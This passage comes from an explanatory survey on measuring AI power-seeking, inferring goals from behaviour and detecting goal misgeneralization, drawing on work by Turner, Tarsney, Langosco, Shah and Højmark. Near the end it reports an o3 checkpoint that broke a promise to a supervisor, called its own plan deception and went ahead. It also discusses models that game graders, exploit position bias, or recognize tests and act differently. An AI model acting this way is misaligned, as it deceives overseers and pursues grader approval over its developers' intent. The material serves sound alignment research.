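Another reply addresses the assumption that agents act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider decision procedures ranging from optimal to random. They find that procedures tend to seek power if they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their parameters can redirect them towards other outcomes. Turner adds in the dissertation that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. These results are relevant to more realistic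 agents, but they are still based on counting settings, so they don't answer the objection about which settings developers are likely to choose.

Thorstad expects capable systems to understand why disempowering people is wrong. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner replies to this kind of argument that a system may know exactly what people want but be motivated to do something else. An answer to a hypothetical question is evidence of what the system knows, but only weak evidence of what it would do.

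#### What follows without any information about goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines which part of the claim holds. It defines one situation as giving a party at least as much power as another if the party can bring about every lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) in the first that it could in the second. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives strictly more power. "Randomly generated" here means that no outcome is favored in advance, that every assignment of values is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

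A bystander in the untouched hall can reproduce anything possible in the locked hall by avoiding doors 3 and 4, and anything possible in the scrambled hall by picking a door at random. Leaving the doors alone therefore gives the bystander more power than either intervention, and an observer can establish this without a goal space. But the comparison can't rank the locked and scrambled halls against each other, because neither contains the other's lotteries, even after relabelling the rooms.

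Tarsney proves that no measure can fill every gap of this kind and still predict what random agents will choose. The proof uses two other ways of assigning a bystander to one of four rooms.

- With a veto, the bystander rules out one room and gets one of the other three at random.
- With a preference, the bystander names one room and gets it half the time, and otherwise gets one of the other three at random.

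If three rooms are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0, the veto gives an expected value of 1 and the preference gives 5/6. If one room is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the veto gives 1/3 and the preference gives 1/2. Neither arrangement gives more power to every person, so an observer who ranks them has made an assumption about how many of the rooms people would be happy with.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception because no situation is better for achieving any goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts more about agents that have a real chance of such power than about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out other options. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be enough to worry people.

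None of this shows whether an agent that gains power takes it from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's.

### What behaviour can and can't reveal about goals

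An observer could try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour instead of assuming a goal space. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons this may fail.

Representational unidentifiability comes from the way rewards are written down. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, provably never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are thus equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can rule out a constant reward function, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including the way the observer saw.

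Experimental unidentifiability comes from watching too few situations. If a bystander always goes to room 1 while every door works, any reward function that ranks room 1 first fits their behavior. Locking door 1 reveals their second choice, and locking that door too reveals their third. To measure how strongly they prefer one room to another, the observer can offer one door that always leads to their second choice and another that leads to their first or last choice with equal probability. The door they pick shows whether they value the second choice above or below the midpoint of the other two. Each further test with adjusted odds halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

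Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can remove all the experimental uncertainty with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. The proofs assume that the party acts optimally and has the same reward function throughout. Those are strong assumptions for people, and an observer can't keep changing people's surroundings to test them. It is easier to run such tests on an AI agent in a simulator, though the agent may still make mistakes.

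The representational kind matters when a measure adds rewards together, even though the equivalent reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In the example where an agent without a key locks doors 3 and 4, the scaled AUP penalty was 0.5. Multiplying the reward for room 3 by 100 doesn't change how anyone would pursue that room, but it raises the penalty to 101/103, or 0.98. Multiplying the reward for room 1 instead lowers it to 0.02. Adding 1 to the reward for every final outcome under all four functions halves the penalty to 0.25.

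Turner and colleagues' remedy for the last problem is to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead of by total attainable utility. Adding the same constant to all the functions, or multiplying them all by the same factor, then makes no difference. For functions with different units, an observer can use Amin and Singh's standard form, which runs from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. This gives every goal the same range, but someone still has to decide whether reaching a broom cupboard should count as much as reaching a hospital bed.

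### Tests for each measure

An observer can check for many of these errors by changing the goal space on purpose and repeating the calculation.

| Measure | Error that hurts most | Direction of the mistake | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attainable utility and POWER | Missing goals or wrong weights | Loss too low if the missing goals are the blocked ones, too high if they are the unaffected ones | Calculate the loss for each goal alone and report the range |
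| AUP penalty | Losses that matter to few goals, coarse states, unequal units | Usually too low, but either way for units | Draw new sets of rewards, add goals that affected people name, and rescale one reward at a time |
| Individual power | Padding with attainable goals that the agent doesn't affect | Loss too low | Remove goals that nobody pursues and recalculate |
| Empowerment and disempowerment | States that are too coarse or too detailed | Loss too low in both examples above | Merge and split states, and check known losses such as a locked door |
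| Influence on behaviour | Actions that are too coarse | Influence too low | Record which option people choose, not just whether they act |
| Agents versus devices | True goal missing | Probability of an agent too low, and falling as the record grows | Add goals, then change the environment and see whether the device description still predicts the behaviour |
| MEG | Class of goals too broad or too narrow | Too high if broad, too low if narrow | Score a simple device with the same class of goals |

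## Detecting a competent agent with the wrong goal

An agent's makers can also be wrong about its goal. They choose a reward function for training, but if two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the agent may learn either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in such an environment can produce an agent that competently pursues an unintended goal once conditions change.

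Suppose the makers of an agent in the hall want it to save heat by locking doors 3 and 4 whenever the rooms behind them are empty. The rooms are empty throughout training, so an agent that always locks the doors earns as much reward as one that checks for people first. When people start using the rooms, the agent that always locks the doors still does so efficiently, but now it locks people out. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent has kept its skills but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

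Two other failures could lock people out. The agent could lose its competence, for example if new lighting confuses its camera and it presses switches at random. The reward function could also be wrong, for example if the makers forgot about people and rewarded the agent for every hour the doors were locked. That agent would earn a high reward for locking people out, whereas a misgeneralizing agent earns a low reward from the function that trained it.

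*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its competence. It argues that the first may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad situations, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

### A formal definition

Langosco and colleagues call the reward function from training the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to maximize the behavioural objective. Their definition builds on the comparison between agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes in new conditions if

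- it earns a low reward according to the intended objective, and
- on average over its paths τ, the goal-based explanation makes the path more probable than the device explanation does: p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Bayes' rule then shows which goals fit the behaviour best:

P(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) × P(R)

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for this failure. The training situations must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a substitute goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn the substitute when it is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

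### Coins, cheese and keys

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it was placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident.

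Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and raising that percentage reduced it further. Varying the scenery and obstacles had not been enough, because the coin was still always at the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the end of a level might want to move right or to reach the wall there. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it was simply moving right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and adding a coin made no noticeable difference to those values. Inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would therefore have led to a different conclusion than watching it play.

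Three further experiments produced similar results.

- **A fixed corner:** a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner.
- **Colour or shape:** an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
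- **Keys and chests:** an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent collected all of them before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

Choosing the gem over the line is a failure only if the makers cared about lines. The training data contained no information about whether they did, so an observer can't call the agent's goal wrong without knowing what its makers intended.

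### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Each goal they considered was either to reach a specific accessible square or to reach the intended goal wherever it was. Lower figures in nats mean a better explanation.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
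| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The probability clearly separates misgeneralization from lost competence, but telling misgeneralization from success requires the reward, since a path to the wrong place is just as goal-directed as one to the right place.

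This was an easy test, because the researchers constructed the paths by rule instead of recording trained agents. For example, the misgeneralizing "agent" took the shortest route to the old location, and the wandering one moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed a memorized route. On the wandering path, the device explanation did only about as well as chance, as it did on Orseau and colleagues' random path. Chance would score 69.3 nats over 50 steps.

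Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has practical limits. It is generally hard to choose a useful prior over goals, meaning how plausible each goal is before the observer sees any behaviour. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices. For example, if one program chooses which doors to lock and another presses the switches, the observer has to decide whether to assess each program or the pair.

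### A definition that asks what the system could do

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if it can do the task well after a better prompt or a little extra training, relative to what learning the task from scratch would take. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without such help. A model misgeneralizes if, in the new conditions, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent that goal internally.

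In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points, even though its observations included the points it had lost. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they classify as a loss of competence. A stuck agent usually loses no points, so the agent did worse when it competently followed the wrong expert.

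The same can happen to a language model that learns from examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked sums. Each sum contained two unknown numbers, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Gopher could also handle sums with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?" Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

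Misgeneralization can also be a matter of degree. In a small game, an agent learned to collect apples and pick up shields against monsters in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, though less than it would have if shields had been its only goal. Training with 100-step episodes solved the problem because the agent then experienced the game without monsters.

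The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. If the CoinRun agent can't recognize a coin in the middle of a level, Shah and colleagues would call that lost competence, while Langosco and colleagues would call it misgeneralization. A short period of extra training could show whether the agent has lost competence by Shah and colleagues' definition. The 2% experiment doesn't show this, because its agents saw coins in random places from the start of training.

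Refusals create the opposite disagreement. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to respond as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because the model now always responded as Alice.

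A system that always gives the same refusal looks like a device, so the comparison of agents and devices would probably miss this failure. Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether the system can still answer, and Barzdukas and colleagues argue that it can. In one variation, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which it could do reliably only by working out the correct answer first. The researchers built these models deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like them, but the models show that a system can fail a task completely and still have the ability to do it.

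### Adding the effect on other people

Measures of influence can show who is affected and how badly, but they can't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because they don't include the intended one. The table combines the loss for others with the system's reward for its intended task and the probability that the system is an agent, all measured in the new conditions.

| Reward for intended task | Probability of agent | Loss for others | Likely explanation |
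|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Large | A wrong goal, competently pursued at other people's expense |
| Low | High | None | A wrong goal that hasn't affected anyone so far |
| Low | Low | Large | A harmful fault, or a goal missing from the observer's list |
| Low | Low | None | Lost competence, or a goal missing from the observer's list |
| High | High | Large | A side effect of the intended task, or a reward function that ignores other people |
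| High | High | None | The intended goal, or a wrong goal that still earns the same reward |
| High | Low | Either | A simple routine that is good enough for the task |

A low reward together with a high probability that the system is an agent is therefore evidence of competent misgeneralization. This evidence is stronger if one unintended goal explains most of the behaviour and the system could still do the intended task. Misgeneralization doesn't require a loss for others. CoinRun is one of the clearest cases, and there is nobody else in the game to affect.

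Such a loss also isn't enough to show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In the Disempower-Grid experiments, the assistants did what their training rewarded, yet bystanders often lost control. Yang and colleagues found the highest rate of disempowerment, 96% of layouts, with an assistant that inferred its user's goal, worked towards it and could freeze the bystander. The rate was 27% for an assistant that had the same abilities but tried to increase the user's empowerment. The objective was at fault because it left out the bystander, so testing whether the assistant had learned it correctly wouldn't have revealed the problem.

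The agent's own empowerment is a poor substitute for a measure of what other people lose. Invalid tool calls can raise the empowerment estimate, and a single-minded agent can score zero while other people lose most of their options.

#### The heat-saving agent

The agent that locks doors 3 and 4 shows how the three results fit together. Suppose again that switches A and B can each lock the doors, but only one works at a time, and a light shows which. People now use both rooms, and pressing a switch wastes a little power, so doing nothing is best for the intended goal. The observer considers two equally plausible goals: locking the doors only when the rooms are empty, and always locking them. The table compares an agent that presses the working switch with a timer that presses A, over ten visits by a bystander who picks each action equally often.

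| System | Correct actions for intended goal | Probability of agent | Bystander's average loss per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, each switch works on half the visits | 0 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 bits |
| Timer, A always works | 0 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 bits |
| Timer, A works on half the visits | 0 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.48 bits |

Given the record, the goal of always locking the doors is also 1,024 times as probable for the agent as the intended one. The agent's own effective empowerment is zero.

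The timer causes a false alarm until the working switch changes. An observer who lists only the intended goal makes the opposite error. The real agent's probability of being an agent falls from 0.95 to 0.04, and it looks like a faulty device.

An outsider may be unable to fill in the reward column. In the matplotlib episode, outsiders could not assess whether the hostile post served the agent's task until its operator described that task.

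### When a wrong belief looks like a wrong goal

A system with the right goal can fail in new conditions because it is mistaken about them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each has worked in the patients so far. Its next patients also take a drug that improves everybody's blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well but make opposite predictions for the new patients.

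| Patients | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

If the first model is true but the AI has learned the second, it will choose treatment 0 and cure 20% of the new patients when it could have cured 80%. It still has the goal its makers intended, but because it earns a low reward and makes the same choice every time, an observer might conclude that it now cares about something else, such as the cost of treatment.

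Even an observer who is certain of the AI's goal can't predict its choice here. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour can rule out at least one action in a new environment, assuming that the AI acts optimally on its beliefs and that those beliefs were accurate in the old environment. Ruling out an action is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old data. In this example, past behaviour rules out neither treatment. To tell a wrong belief from a wrong goal, the observer could give the AI correct information about the second drug and see whether its choice changes.

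### Changing the surroundings

Watching an agent for longer in the same conditions doesn't help distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions there. One way round this is to choose the environments, as Amin and Singh do. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if an agent's choices are partly random in a particular way, observing it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, is enough to recover its reward function up to a constant.

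The tests on trained agents follow the same principle, since moving the coin separates it from the end of the level. A similar test for a language model can simply reorder the answers to a multiple-choice question. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer was always A in the biased training data, and the models learned to choose answers by position rather than by content.

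Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran such tests on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and the other 96 learned more than one in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

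To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of Y − score of X))

An object that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents never had to choose between such pairs in training, so this is good evidence that they had stable preferences in unfamiliar conditions.

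Agents that learned a second goal also kept some of their preferences from the first stage of training, even for features the second goal didn't have. An observer who knows only an agent's latest task can therefore miss an older goal. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably.

These agents generally preferred shape to colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines preferred colour. Observers should therefore test the particular agent that concerns them instead of relying on a general rule about what agents learn. However, Brown and Young found that a simple model with few variables could predict many preferences from the training history, which could help observers choose what to test first.

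### Changing what the agent believes

Some goals are hard to tell apart by changing an agent's surroundings. In training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs to determine its reward. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, and both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Arghal and colleagues warn that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because appearing helpful may serve a misaligned goal.

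*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's beliefs through training rather than telling it in the prompt what the grader wants. Prompting isn't a reliable test because a capable model may recognize the test and behave accordingly.

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader rewards and what another party wants. The documents never show how a model behaves, so it can't simply copy the behaviour.
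2. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards, for example, double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

Two parties with opposite preferences are essential. In early experiments with one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership wanted that style and adopted it. The change looked like obedience to the law, but the model was still trying to please the leadership.

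The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(grader doesn't want f, other party does)

R is how often the model shows feature f, and logit R = ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive result means the model agrees with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since that version still favoured users more than the original model did.

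#### Broken promises

They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
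|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the model's belief about what the grader rewarded changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. An observer who saw only this honest behaviour could not have known that it depended heavily on what the model believed about the grader.

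The result also bears on the scepticism of Thorstad, who accepts that some misgeneralized goals will escape detection, but notes that many known examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to a catastrophe. Thorstad adds that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. The broken promises aren't a catastrophe either, and o3 is far from the strongest model today. But in one published transcript, understanding why a plan was wrong did not stop the late checkpoint from carrying it out. It recalled that leadership regarded broken commitments as a serious failure, described its own plan as deception and went ahead.

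This counts as goal misgeneralization if the intended objective is what the leadership wants, because the model then competently pursues something else. If the intended objective is whatever the grader rewards, the model has succeeded and the fault is in the grader. The test also can't show whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

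A positive result is more informative than a negative one, because if the two copies behave alike, the model may not care about the grader or may have failed to recall the documents during the task. The extra training could change the model in other ways, and a more capable model might notice that its new beliefs are artificial. The method compares only the parties the researchers name, so some other goal could matter more than any of them. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run.

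The same design could measure a bystander's loss instead of coding style or broken promises. One copy of an agent would learn that its grader penalizes harm to bystanders but its user doesn't mind it, and the other would learn that its user minds such harm but its grader doesn't penalize it. If bystanders lost much more control around the second copy, the agent's restraint would depend on what it believed the grader would penalize. Only someone who can retrain the agent, usually its developer, can run this test. A bystander can at most change the surroundings, for example by propping a door open and seeing what the agent does.
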